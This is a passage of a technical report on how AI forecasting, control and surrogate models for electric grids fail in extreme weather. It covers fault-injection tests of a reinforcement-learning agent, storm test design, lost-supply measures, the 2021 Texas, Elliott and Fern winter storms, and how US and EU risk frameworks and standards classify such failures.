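- *Actions changed* is the number of steps at which the faults led the agent to choose a different action.
- *Survival time* is the number of steps before the grid fails.
- *Time to recover* is the number of steps from the lowest reward after a fault to the highest reward that follows.

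The first three metrics measure the agent's robustness, and the last measures its resilience. At the lowest fault rate, survival time (the number of steps before the grid failed) was about 95% of normal. Total reward and survival time both stayed above 90% of normal in most cases, but not when a new fault began at every step.

| Chance of a new fault per step | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Hours from first fault to lowest reward | Hours to recover |
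|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.1 | 40 | 44 |
| 40% | 14.8 | 36 | 40 |
| 60% | 19.3 | 38 | 34 |
| 80% | 26.6 | 40 | 33 |
| 100% | 33.7 | 36 | 34 |

The agent changed its action more often as faults became more frequent, and the new actions had almost nothing in common with the original ones (a similarity score of 0.005 or less, where identical actions score 1). The agent also acted more often to earn the same reward, which in a real substation would mean unnecessary switching and wear.

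Recovery was slow. A typical fault was over in half an hour, but performance took a day and a half or more to reach its lowest point and about as long to improve again. A wrong switching action changes the layout of the grid, and the effects can continue after the reading is correct again. Recovery times were shorter at high fault rates, but this isn't a sign of greater resilience, because drops in performance were more frequent and a new one may have cut the recovery short. The definition of recovery also requires only a highest point after the lowest one, not a return to normal.

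An average survival of 95% could mean that every episode ended slightly early, or that two of the 35 failed almost at once and the others were unaffected. An operator would find the second case much more alarming. The area between the reward curves with and without faults went from 47 to 146, 55, 111 and then 78 as the fault rate rose. These values follow so little pattern that chance probably had a large influence on them.

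Tjhay and colleagues also trained an attacker to choose the most harmful moments and readings to attack. It cut total reward, survival time and reward per action to below 30% of normal, although it changed only 53 actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 for the most frequent random faults. Which actions change, and when, evidently matters more than how many. Weather is not targeted in this way, but it can cause harmful combinations of faults that almost never occur when faults are random and independent.

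### Sensors that fail together

The random faults in this study were independent of one another. Real sensors often share a communication link, a power supply or a building, so ice or floodwater can silence them all at once. Suppose five sensors each fail 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five are down at the same moment is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose that the five also send their data over one link, which fails 1% of the time. All five are then missing at least 1% of the time, over 30,000 times as often.

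The shared link would hardly show in any single sensor's fault record, because it raises the share of time each sensor is missing only from 5% to 5.95%. A tester who matched every sensor's fault rate exactly but drew the faults independently would still leave out almost all the cases in which the five fail together. Over 35 episodes of 8,064 steps each, independent faults would be expected to produce such a case in fewer than one step in total, compared with about 2,800 steps with the shared link.

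Losing five readings at one site is also worse than losing five scattered ones, because it leaves state estimation with no neighbouring readings from which to work out the missing values.

The study by Tjhay and colleagues also left out damage to the grid itself. Its agent received wrong readings from a healthy network with spare capacity to absorb some bad decisions. In RL2Grid, the network loses lines but the agent's readings are correct. A storm disrupts both the network and the readings, often in the same places. An agent that passes each test separately could still fail when it has to find a safe action for a damaged grid that it can't fully observe.

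### A storm test

A more realistic test would combine outages, lower limits, lost data and unusual demand in the same episode. The combination has to be physically possible. Cold air raises the limits of power lines, so an ice storm shouldn't come with lower ones. A line of thunderstorms at the end of a heatwave can produce all four conditions. For a 118-bus grid, the settings might be:

| Disturbance | Example setting |
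|---|---|
| Outages | Four lines along the storm's path fail within two hours |
| Line limits | 16% lower across the grid |
| Data | All readings from two neighbouring substations freeze at their last values for six hours |
| Demand | 10% above the highest value in the agent's training data |

The values are invented, and a utility should replace them with figures from its own worst events. The data loss should begin near the damaged lines, soon after they fail. The tester should vary the storm's path and timing to create a few hundred versions, and keep all of them out of the agent's training. Otherwise the agent may learn patterns specific to the storm generator instead of how to handle storms.

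Testing an agent only on the full storm would show that it fails but not why. Four disturbances, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, and the tester can run them all. Suppose the agent survives 97% of episodes with each disturbance alone. If the effects were independent, it should survive about 0.97⁴, or 89%, of episodes with all four. If it survives only 50%, most of the danger comes from the combination, which tests of single disturbances would miss.

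Every version of the storm should also be run with two other controllers, one that does nothing and one that follows rules. The rule-based controller stays idle while all lines are safely below their limits and reconnects lines when it can. Otherwise, it simulates a short list of familiar actions and takes the one that most reduces the worst overload. It must receive the same frozen readings as the agent for the comparison to be fair. The do-nothing controller uses no readings, so lost data can't make it worse, and an agent that does worse than this controller is adding to the damage.

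Testers need to compare results with and without the agent storm by storm. Suppose the grid survives 60 of 100 storms if nobody acts and 70 with the agent. The agent may have saved the grid in 12 storms and lost it in two that it would otherwise have survived, or saved it in 35 and lost it in 25. The average improvement is the same, but few operators would accept the second agent. No controller can save the grid in every storm, so it also helps to estimate how many storms were survivable by running a slow search with full knowledge of the true grid.

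Storms are easy to simulate in large numbers, which allows much firmer statistics than the handful of real storms available for testing a forecast. If an agent survives 300 independent storms out of 300, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is 1% per storm. The bound applies only to storms like those the generator produces, so it doesn't cover kinds of damage that the tester left out.

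The same storms can be used to test a surrogate. At each step, the tester gives the surrogate the damaged network with the lower limits, has it screen the next possible failures, and compares the failures it flags as dangerous with those identified by a full physical calculation. Running the surrogate once with the true state of the grid and once with the frozen readings separates its own errors from those caused by bad data.

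Grid2Op would need changes for this purpose. In RL2Grid, an episode ends as soon as the grid fails to meet the full demand or part of it becomes isolated. A controller that disconnects 50 megawatts of demand to save the rest of a city therefore gets the same survival time as one that lets the whole grid collapse at that moment. In a severe storm, limited load shedding may be the best action available, so the test should let the episode continue and record how much supply customers lose and for how long.

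## From a wrong output to lost supply

A test can show that a forecast is 3,200 megawatts too low or that an agent chooses a harmful switching action, but not how many customers would lose power. That also depends on the barriers between the model's output and the customer, such as reserve, imports from other regions, protective relays and the people who check the model's work. The storm that causes the error can weaken several of these barriers at once.

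### How an error reaches customers

A forecast that is too low can leave too little generation scheduled. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry into that month's freeze, the slowest power stations need more than 24 hours to start, so someone has to notice the error at least a day ahead. On 11 February, MISO's forecast for the southern part of its grid was still about 4.7 gigawatts, or 15%, below the peak demand of the 15th. MISO guarded against a shortfall by ordering about 8.5 gigawatts of slow-starting generation that day as a precaution, including 5.5 gigawatts in the south. At the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid north of Texas, a team that assesses uncertainty warned operators that the demand forecasts for the following week might be too low.

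If nobody corrects the error, it uses up reserve that would otherwise cover plant failures. Once the reserve is gone, operators depend on imports, customers who have agreed to cut their use, and backup fuel. How well these work depends on the storm. MISO imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from the east during the freeze because the weather there was milder, whereas Texas can import only slightly more than 1,000. Of the 14 Texas generating units that tried to switch to a backup fuel, 12 failed to switch or had outages on the new fuel. In SPP's region, 37 of 38 switched successfully.

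A surrogate model can classify a dangerous state as safe, for example by failing to detect that the loss of one line would overload another. The operator then leaves the flows as they are, and if the first line fails, the overload can spread from line to line. A full physical simulation could catch the error, but operators may not run one on a case that the surrogate has already classified as safe.

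A control system can fail by taking a harmful action or by taking a good one too late. Early on 15 February 2021, the frequency of the Texas grid fell so low that operators had nine minutes to raise it before relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid. Frequency stayed below the critical level for more than four minutes. An AI system that needed ten minutes to find the best way to shed load would have acted too late. Operators can block harmful actions with fixed rules, a quick simulation or human approval, but each check leaves less time to act.

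Some AI systems could cut supply even when there is no shortage. Stewart and colleagues describe a wildfire monitoring system that can switch off a power line when its model detects a high fire risk nearby. A false alarm would leave customers without power, but missing a fire could be much worse. A second sensor or a camera can catch some false alarms if the check doesn't take too long.

Finally, an AI system can mislead an operator. An alarm assistant might leave out the one alarm that matters, or an overconfident forecast might lead the operator to delay asking neighbouring grids for help. The operator can catch such errors using information that doesn't pass through the model, such as a direct reading of the grid's frequency. But Stewart and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may do fewer manual checks, so faults can go unnoticed until they become critical.

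### Measures of lost supply

Let D be demand in a given hour and G the supply available to meet it, including reserve and imports. The *probability of shortfall* is

P(D > G)

It counts a shortage of 10 megawatts the same as one of 10,000. *Expected unserved energy* also takes account of the size and length of the shortage:

EUE = Σ E[max(0, D − G)] × Δt

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, Δt is the length of each period, and the sum usually covers a season or a year. The result is in megawatt-hours.

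Neither figure measures how long each customer goes without power. Suppose a grid with 10 million identical customers has to shed 9% of its demand for six hours. If the operator disconnects the same 900,000 customers throughout, each loses six hours. If the operator rotates the outage every hour, 5.4 million customers lose one hour each. Both cases have the same unserved energy and the same average interruption time per customer served (SAIDI), 32 minutes. The average time per interruption (CAIDI) is six hours in the first case and one hour in the second.

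In freezing weather, that difference can affect whether people survive. FERC and NERC found that Texas operators had difficulty rotating outages in 2021. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died during the freeze, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

### An invented cold night

Suppose demand is 3,200 megawatts above forecast, the same error as in the earlier example of a decision tree on a very cold night. Freezing removes 2,000 megawatts more generation than expected, and the operator holds 2,500 in reserve. The shortfall is

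3,200 + 2,000 − 2,500 = 2,700 MW

Over six hours, that shortfall comes to 16,200 megawatt-hours if nobody does anything else. If the operator imports 1,000 megawatts, agreed cutbacks save 900 and a public appeal saves 300, the shortfall drops to 500 megawatts, or 3,000 megawatt-hours. Customers then lose over 80% less energy, even though the forecast error is the same.

There is no single correct way to divide the loss between the model and the weather, because the amounts that could have been prevented by correcting each one add up to more than the whole loss. With a correct forecast, the reserve would have covered the 2,000 megawatts of frozen plants and no customer would have lost power, which would have prevented the entire loss of 16,200 megawatt-hours. With the wrong forecast but no unexpected freezing, the grid would have been 700 megawatts short and would have lost 4,200 megawatt-hours,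 which is 12,000 fewer.

Even a perfect forecast might not have prevented all of the loss. The operator would have known to schedule another 3,200 megawatts, but those plants would have faced the same cold. If a fifth of them had frozen, the grid would still have been 140 megawatts short.

### When both failures share a cause

Suppose the forecast fails this badly on 1% of winter days and the plants fail on 2%. If the failures are independent, they coincide on 0.02% of days, or once in 50 winters of 100 days each. If the plants fail on half of the days when the forecast fails, because the same kind of cold causes both, the failures coincide on 0.5% of days, or once every two winters. The combination is then 25 times as frequent, although each failure is as rare as before.

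The next table applies the shortfalls from the invented night to both cases, assuming each shortfall lasts six hours and operators take no emergency measures.

| | Independent failures | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail (16,200 MWh lost) | 0.02% of days | 0.5% of days |
| Only the forecast fails (4,200 MWh lost) | 0.98% of days | 0.5% of days |
| Probability of shortfall | 1% of days | 1% of days |
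| Expected unserved energy per winter | 4,440 MWh | 10,200 MWh |

Correlation doesn't change the probability of shortfall, because every forecast failure causes a shortage and the reserve can cover a plant failure that occurs alone. But it makes the shortages larger, and expected unserved energy more than doubles. An assessor who looked only at the probability of shortfall would miss this effect.

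### Three winter storms

In February 2021, Texas shed load even though the day-ahead demand forecast was almost exactly right. ERCOT's forecast of peak demand on 15 February was 8.95% too low (nearly 6,900 megawatts) five days ahead and 0.05% too low (about 38 megawatts) one day ahead. But an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two days, and load shedding in Texas reached 20,000 megawatts. Load shedding across ERCOT, MISO and SPP totaled 23,418 megawatts, the largest controlled load shedding in US history.

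The day-ahead error is uncertain because ERCOT had disconnected many customers, so nobody could measure what full demand would have been. FERC and NERC instead compared the forecast with an estimate of 76,819 megawatts. The highest demand that ERCOT served was 69,871 megawatts, on the previous evening.

The inquiry attributes the emergency to power stations that weren't prepared for the cold and to a shortage of natural gas. Neither is a forecasting error, and FERC and NERC don't blame AI for either. In describing the forecast, they say ERCOT used "multiple forecast models" for different parts of the day, but they don't say whether any used machine learning. A better forecast five days ahead would probably have helped only a little, since many of the extra plants would have faced the same cold and gas shortage.

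Predicting how much generation would be available was the harder problem. Across the affected region, 81% of the outages caused by freezing occurred at temperatures above the minimum that the unit's owner said it was designed for. Any forecast that relied on those limits, whether from a learned model or an engineer's spreadsheet, would have greatly overestimated the available generation.

Load shedding also cut power to gas facilities that supplied power stations. An automatic controller that chose which circuits to disconnect by size alone could do the same, and each round of load shedding could then reduce the fuel supply further.

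The day-ahead forecast error was much larger in the eastern United States during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. At 5:45 a.m. on 23 December, PJM forecast demand of 119,745 megawatts for 8 a.m. the next day. A presentation by Sotkiewicz on PJM's performance gives the error as −8.62%, or roughly 11,000 megawatts too low. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* reports that temperatures fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours on 23 December, the steepest drop in a decade. The storm also hit on a holiday weekend, when demand follows a different pattern than on an ordinary cold day.

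Power station failures were about four times as large as the forecast error. Outages in PJM reached 46,000 megawatts, according to PA Environment Daily (2024). *NEWS PRESENTATION* (Heins) reproduces slides from the federal inquiry showing 90,500 megawatts of simultaneous unplanned outages across the eastern grid, or 13% of the generation that planners had expected to have that winter.

PJM's operators still avoided interruptions by using several emergency procedures and asking the public to save electricity, and at times they helped neighbouring grids, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of PJM's review. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) acknowledges that some of those neighbours had outages. The published error figures show how wrong PJM's forecast was, but not what kind of model produced it, so they aren't evidence for or against machine learning.

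During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, customers lost power mostly because ice and trees brought down local lines, not because operators shed load. A perfect demand forecast or a perfect control agent on the high-voltage grid would not have prevented that damage.

| Storm | Demand forecast | Generation unavailable | Load shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas freeze, February 2021 (ERCOT) | 8.95% too low five days ahead, 0.05% too low one day ahead | 34,000 MW on average for over two days | 20,000 MW at the peak |
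| Elliott, December 2022 (PJM) | 8.62% too low about a day ahead | 46,000 MW at the peak | None |
| Fern, January 2026 | Too high in Texas | 18,000–19,000 MW on average in PJM | None on the high-voltage grid |

PJM's day-ahead error was larger than the one in Texas but led to no load shedding, whereas the Texas error preceded the worst load shedding on record. Barriers explain part of this difference. PJM's emergency measures were enough to cover its shortage, while Texas had lost generation equal to nearly half its record winter demand and could import very little power.

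None of these accounts of the three storms lists an AI error as a cause of lost supply. This is only weak evidence that AI has never caused an outage in extreme weather. AI rarely controls the high-voltage grid, so it has few opportunities to cause an outage directly. A bad forecast is more likely, but if investigators don't record which model produced it, a learned model's error will look like any other forecasting error. To establish the cause, they would need the archived forecast, the model's version and inputs, and a record of how operators used the forecast.

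### What would have happened without the AI system

An AI forecast that is wrong by 3,200 megawatts may still be better than the one it replaced. A fair evaluation compares how much supply customers lost with the AI system to how much they would have lost with the previous method, given the same storm, plant failures and reserve. A replay of the event should give the previous method only the information available at the time.

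On the invented night, suppose the previous method was a straight line fitted to temperature and demand, and its forecast would have been 1,200 megawatts too low. The shortfall would have been 700 megawatts and the loss 4,200 megawatt-hours, so the learned model increased the loss by 12,000 megawatt-hours. If the straight-line forecast would have been 3,600 megawatts too low, the loss would have been 18,600 megawatt-hours, so the learned model reduced the loss by 2,400 megawatt-hours.

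The comparison also has to include how staff adjust each model's forecasts. Suppose the old model's forecast would have been 3,600 megawatts too low, but staff knew from experience that it underestimated demand in severe cold and routinely added 2,500 megawatts. The adjusted forecast would have been 1,100 megawatts too low, and customers would have lost 3,600 megawatt-hours. If staff trust the new model and add nothing, customers lose 16,200 megawatt-hours, more than four times as much, even though the new model is more accurate on its own. Forecasters in the southeastern United States credited such experience with most of their improvement after Elliott.

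Comparing the years before and after a utility adopts an AI system can be misleading. PJM's outages peaked at 16,119 megawatts during a cold spell in January 2024, compared with 46,000 during Winter Storm Elliott. PA Environment Daily reports that fewer gas wells froze and pipelines had few disruptions. A grid operator that had installed a new forecasting model in 2023 could easily have credited it with the drop in outages.

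Some learned tools seem to have prevented outages. Stewart and colleagues describe a system at the utility Entergy Louisiana that reroutes power around problems and uses smart meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failure, so that crews can replace them first. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption, or about 90 minutes per outage.

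These figures are second-hand and not specific to storms. They are also hard to verify, because once a crew has replaced a transformer, nobody can tell whether the old one would have failed. A utility could estimate the benefit by recording the model's warnings for a few months without acting on them and counting how many of the flagged transformers failed. It would have to exclude any transformer whose failure could endanger people.

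Stewart and colleagues cite a study in which forecasting with machine learning and real-time sensor data reduced imbalances between supply and demand by up to 30%. That figure is the best result, and an imbalance that reserves can cover doesn't interrupt supply. The evidence that learned forecasts reduce errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevent outages.

### Idaho National Laboratory's consequence assessment

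Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory assessed what could happen if AI systems at electric utilities failed. They divided each system's performance into availability (whether it is running), accuracy, and speed. The importance of each depends on the task. Speed, for example, is essential for a system that must detect a fallen line before it starts a fire, but not for a planning tool. If a utility loses its tool for locating faults, staff can probably do the work by hand, but losing the system that manages outages may mean customers wait longer for their power to return.

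The researchers then considered 11 uses of AI and ten ways to attack a machine learning system, from a list by OWASP, an organisation that works on software security. For each combination they judged the possible consequences, including the size and duration of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment, cost, and whether staff could still understand the state of the grid. They gave each combination a colour from green to red. They also rated what could happen if a utility did not use AI for a task.

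| Use of AI | Consequence if the AI system fails | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Locating or detecting faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

Autonomous control received the highest rating because a single wrong output can act on the grid directly. In one of the researchers' examples, false frequency or phase angle data cause the system to separate parts of the grid or reconnect them when it shouldn't. For fault detection, the researchers were also concerned about not using AI, because manual work may not keep up when a storm causes damage in many places, and an undetected fallen line can start a fire.

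The assessment covers deliberate attacks, not weather, but some of the consequences would be the same. One forecasting entry describes an attacker who alters a model to flatten its predictions and hide extremes such as cold snaps. A decision tree trained without data on severe cold also flattens these extremes, and would leave the operator just as short of generation. A frozen wind sensor can have the same effect as a falsified reading. However, an attacker can choose the worst moment, and a storm can damage power stations and lines as well as the model's inputs. The assessment doesn't consider this combined damage.

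The ratings are expert judgements without probabilities, so readers can't tell from them whether autonomous control would cause more outages than it prevents. Stewart and colleagues caution that a use of AI with moderate consequences at one utility may have high consequences at another. Anyone who reuses their tables should check the entries, because the descriptions listed under cybersecurity concern thermostats and household demand and evidently belong to another use.

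## How risk assessments classify the threat

Idaho National Laboratory rated what could happen if someone attacked a utility's AI systems. To add storms to such an assessment, a utility has to decide which category the failure belongs to, how likely it is and who is responsible for it. AI risk schemes classify risks mainly by whether anyone intended harm and where the system failed, while infrastructure schemes classify them by hazard, such as cold or flood. A freeze that causes errors in a demand model fits both kinds of scheme, but usually as two unconnected entries, with the AI failure listed without the probability of the weather and the cold spell listed without its effect on the model.

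### Sorting by intent and point of failure

The US Department of Energy's 2024 assessment divides the risks of AI in energy infrastructure into four categories:

- *Unintentional failure*, in which an AI system does harm without anyone meaning it to.
- *Attacks on AI*, in which someone manipulates a system or its data.
- *Hostile use of AI*, in which an attacker uses AI as a tool against the grid.
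- *Compromise of the supply chain*, in which a utility installs a model or code that someone has already tampered with.

The department lists bias, extrapolation, misalignment and energy use as types of unintentional failure. Bias is a systematic error that a model often picks up from its data. A misaligned system pursues a different goal from its operators'. Energy use differs from the other types because an AI system can work perfectly and still add to the load on the grid. The department's example of extrapolation is an energy storage model that encounters extreme weather, so storms fall under that category.

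However, the label "extrapolation" describes only what happened to the model. A storage model may also extrapolate because the utility has installed a new type of battery. But extreme cold, unlike a new battery, can freeze the gas plants that would have to make up for the model's error.

In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued guidelines for infrastructure operators that divide AI risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists brittleness, the tendency to break down in unfamiliar conditions, among the design failures. An AI failure caused by a freeze also has to go in the third category, because the other two require an attacker. This classification suggests that someone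 made a mistake. But suppose a supplier states that its demand model is valid down to −8 °C, and the utility runs it at −16 °C because it has nothing better. Any resulting failure would count as one of design or implementation, even though the design isn't obviously deficient and the utility couldn't control the weather.

Security specialists often start from a *threat model*, which describes who might attack a system, what they know and which parts they can reach. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations contains one. An assessor can adapt the method to weather by dropping the attacker and keeping the list of exposed parts, because a sensor or data link can deliver false values whether someone has tampered with it or ice has blocked it.

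The older *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012 for federal information systems, covers storms more fully than the AI schemes do. It divides threat sources into adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. The environmental group includes floods, windstorms and even sunspots. The structural group covers equipment and software that fail in conditions beyond their expected operating range. A demand model that fails in record cold fits both groups, and an assessor using the guide can list both.

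NIST is preparing guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note from April, lists examples of AI systems with features that would make them more trustworthy, but it offers no new set of categories. One example is a monitoring system whose operators watch for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity". Another is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors. Both would help in a storm, and a utility could specify a verified region, such as temperatures from −8 to 40 °C and cold spells of up to four days. But the note contains no test or requirement, and it puts less emphasis on weather than on robustness against adversaries, which it stresses at every stage of a system's life.

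The four kinds of change that extreme weather causes show where the two 2024 schemes work and where they don't.

| Change | Example | Department of Energy | DHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Colder than any hour in the training data | Unintentional failure: extrapolation | Design failure |
| Changed relation | Schools close, so demand is lower at the same temperature | Unintentional failure, but no listed type fits well | Design failure, if the model should have allowed for closures |
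| Bad measurements | Ice blocks a wind sensor | Unintentional failure, but no listed type fits well | Design failure, if the system should have detected the fault |
| Altered grid | A surrogate assumes that a fallen line is still in service | Unintentional failure: extrapolation, if the model receives the layout as an input | Design failure |

Bad measurements are the most awkward case, because the schemes put an iced sensor and a falsified reading in very different categories. Separating them makes sense for estimating likelihood but less for choosing countermeasures, since comparing readings from neighbouring sensors could reveal either fault. If different teams handle the two categories, both may buy or build the same check, or each may assume that the other has done so.

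### What the sector assessments left out

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and then every year. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, covering all 16 official sectors, including energy, and one subsector. The US Government Accountability Office's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) compared them with six steps that a sound assessment should include.

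| Step | Assessments that completed it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two were incomplete; one of them, for example, named no sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Likelihood, in all but one |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | A measure that combines likelihood and harm |
| Identify countermeasures | 16 of 17 | One assessment named none |
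| Match countermeasures to risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did this in part, ten not at all |

The office withheld the names of the sectors because the assessments may contain sensitive information. Still, none of the 17 assessments measured the level of risk, so the energy assessment can't have measured it.

For a storm, failing to match countermeasures to risks matters as much as omitting how likely each risk is. One assessment mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable without naming them. In a freeze, operating reserve can cover demand that exceeds the forecast, but it can't replace the readings a state estimator has stopped receiving. A list of good measures can therefore look complete even if none of them addresses a particular failure.

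Even the office's definition of likelihood, the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", suits an attack better than a storm. Taken literally, it gives severe cold a likelihood close to 100% for a decision tree trained without data from such weather. That figure would be correct, but a utility also needs to know how often such cold occurs.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and how fast AI was changing. Officials at CISA, the DHS agency that coordinated the work, added that the sectors had little historical data on AI failures. DHS's instructions had also left out likelihood. A new template in August 2024 provided for percentages or rankings but still didn't fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed to fill the gap by 31 March 2025. According to the Accountability Office, the recommendation was still open in February 2026, and completion was expected on 31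 March 2027.

### Whether the 2024 documents still count

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of sector assessments was due. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* noted at the time that lawyers were still working out the full effect. A new order on 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind only those actions that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI.

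Revocation therefore did not automatically cancel either 2024 document, but it did remove the order that required a new assessment every year. Neither document was ever binding, since the DHS guidelines are voluntary for operators and the Department of Energy's report is an analysis. The office that wrote the energy report has since moved on to a programme called AI-FORTS, which the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes as aligned with the present administration's orders. A utility can still use the 2024 categories to describe risks, but it would be unwise to present them as current federal policy.

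### Sorting by hazard

Infrastructure planners usually start with the event instead of the component. An *all-hazards* assessment considers every serious cause of disruption, from floods and equipment failures to sabotage. The EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities uses this approach. Member states must assess natural and man-made risks to essential services, including electricity, at least every four years. They also had to name their critical operators by 17 July 2026. Operators must assess their own risks within nine months of being notified of their status, so many first assessments are due around spring 2027. They must also take measures to prevent disruption and consider climate adaptation when doing so.

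The directive leaves cybersecurity to a companion law, NIS2, which also requires an all-hazards approach. NIS2 protects computer systems and their physical surroundings, so it clearly covers a flood in a server room. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Ice that cuts a data link clearly qualifies because the data are no longer available. The definition doesn't obviously cover an undamaged demand model that receives correct temperatures but produces a forecast 3,200 megawatts too low. Every computer works as intended, nobody has altered any data, and the forecast arrives on time, although a lawyer could argue that a useless forecast compromises the service. If customers then lose power, the critical entities directive applies because an essential service has failed, whatever the model did, but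 a near miss could go unreported under both laws.

Electricity also has its own EU regulation on risk preparedness, from 2019. National authorities and the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, have to develop crisis scenarios based on at least three groups of risks:

- rare and extreme natural hazards;
- accidents that go beyond the N-1 criterion;
- the consequences of other events, such as malicious attacks and fuel shortages.

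The method has to rank risks by impact and probability and consider how they correlate across borders. This is much closer to what a storm assessment needs than anything in the AI schemes. The regulation doesn't mention AI, but planners are free to add a failed AI forecast to a cold-spell scenario, along with frozen plants and a gas shortage.

North American standards go into more detail about temperature. Under NERC's standard EOP-012, the owner of a power station calculates an *extreme cold weather temperature* for each site. Only 0.2% of the site's hourly temperatures in December, January and February since 2000 have been that low or lower. That is about four hours per winter on average, and most of them come in a few severe cold spells. The owner has to protect the plant against freezing at that temperature. Because the record starts in 2000, it leaves out the freeze of December 1989,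 when Texas shed load.

Another standard, TPL-008, requires planners of the high-voltage grid to study how it would perform in an extreme heat event and an extreme cold event, chosen from at least 40 years of temperature data. NERC's operations planning standard, TOP-002, requires grid operators to have a process for extreme cold that includes a five-day hourly forecast, with expected demand and reserve needs. The standard doesn't specify how operators should test the model that produces the demand forecast.

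These standards can leave three parts of the same utility using weather records from different periods. Suppose the coldest night of the past 40 years was in 1989. Grid planners may simulate that night, while the power station is protected only against temperatures recorded since 2000 and the demand model is trained on the last ten winters. Each department can meet its own requirements without anyone checking whether the demand forecast would work on a night like the one in 1989.

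US federal policy is moving away from the all-hazards approach. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) announced a shift to a "risk-informed approach" for critical infrastructure. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) still names wildfires, hurricanes and space weather among the risks that local investment should address. But MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that CISA's new strategy gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and focuses on removing adversaries from infrastructure. The agency also plans to help the White House develop a National Risk Register to quantify infrastructure risks, which could supply some of the missing likelihoods if it includes weather. NERC's temperature standards are unaffected because they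 have their own basis in federal law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems by their purpose and places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* uses, which include AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a protective function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors.

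An AI system that detects a fallen line and disconnects it before it starts a fire would almost certainly qualify as high-risk, while a chatbot that answers questions about operating procedures probably would not. The demand forecaster is harder to classify. Its failure can endanger people, as the deaths during the 2021 Texas freeze suggest, but only after the reserve and several other barriers have also failed. Under the narrower description, it would fall outside the high-risk class because it doesn't directly protect anything and the grid needs some forecast to function. It could still contribute to more harm than many systems in that class.

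For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system or the environment" in which they operate. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this. Read literally, the requirement covers bad measurements better than unfamiliar weather. A frozen wind sensor is plainly a fault in the environment, but a temperature of −16 °C is not a fault, and an accurate reading of it is not an error or inconsistency.

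Other articles narrow this gap. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage known or reasonably foreseeable risks and tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy. A provider that knows the temperature range of its training data can foresee problems outside that range, so the instructions could sensibly include "not tested below −8 °C". For electricity systems, the provider checks its own compliance, without an independent inspection body.

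The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to electricity supply and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system in use before the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Whether retraining a demand model each autumn counts as a significant change will depend on what else changes with it.

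If providers apply a *harmonised standard* that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the law presumes that they meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting such standards, including one on accuracy and robustness, but they missed their original 2025 deadline, which was one reason for the postponement. Several international standards already exist, although none brings this legal presumption by itself. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks.

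That last series includes methods for proving that small changes in a model's inputs cause only small changes in its output. In symbols, the aim is to show that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

where x′ is a slightly altered version of the input x, and δ and ε are the limits on the change in input and output. This is useful against noisy sensors. But suppose a neural network's demand forecast levels off below −8 °C, as a decision tree's does. Its output at −16 °C hardly changes when the temperature reading changes, so it passes the test easily while its forecast is 3,200 megawatts too low. A certificate for this kind of robustness doesn't show that a model can extrapolate.

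### One entry in a risk register

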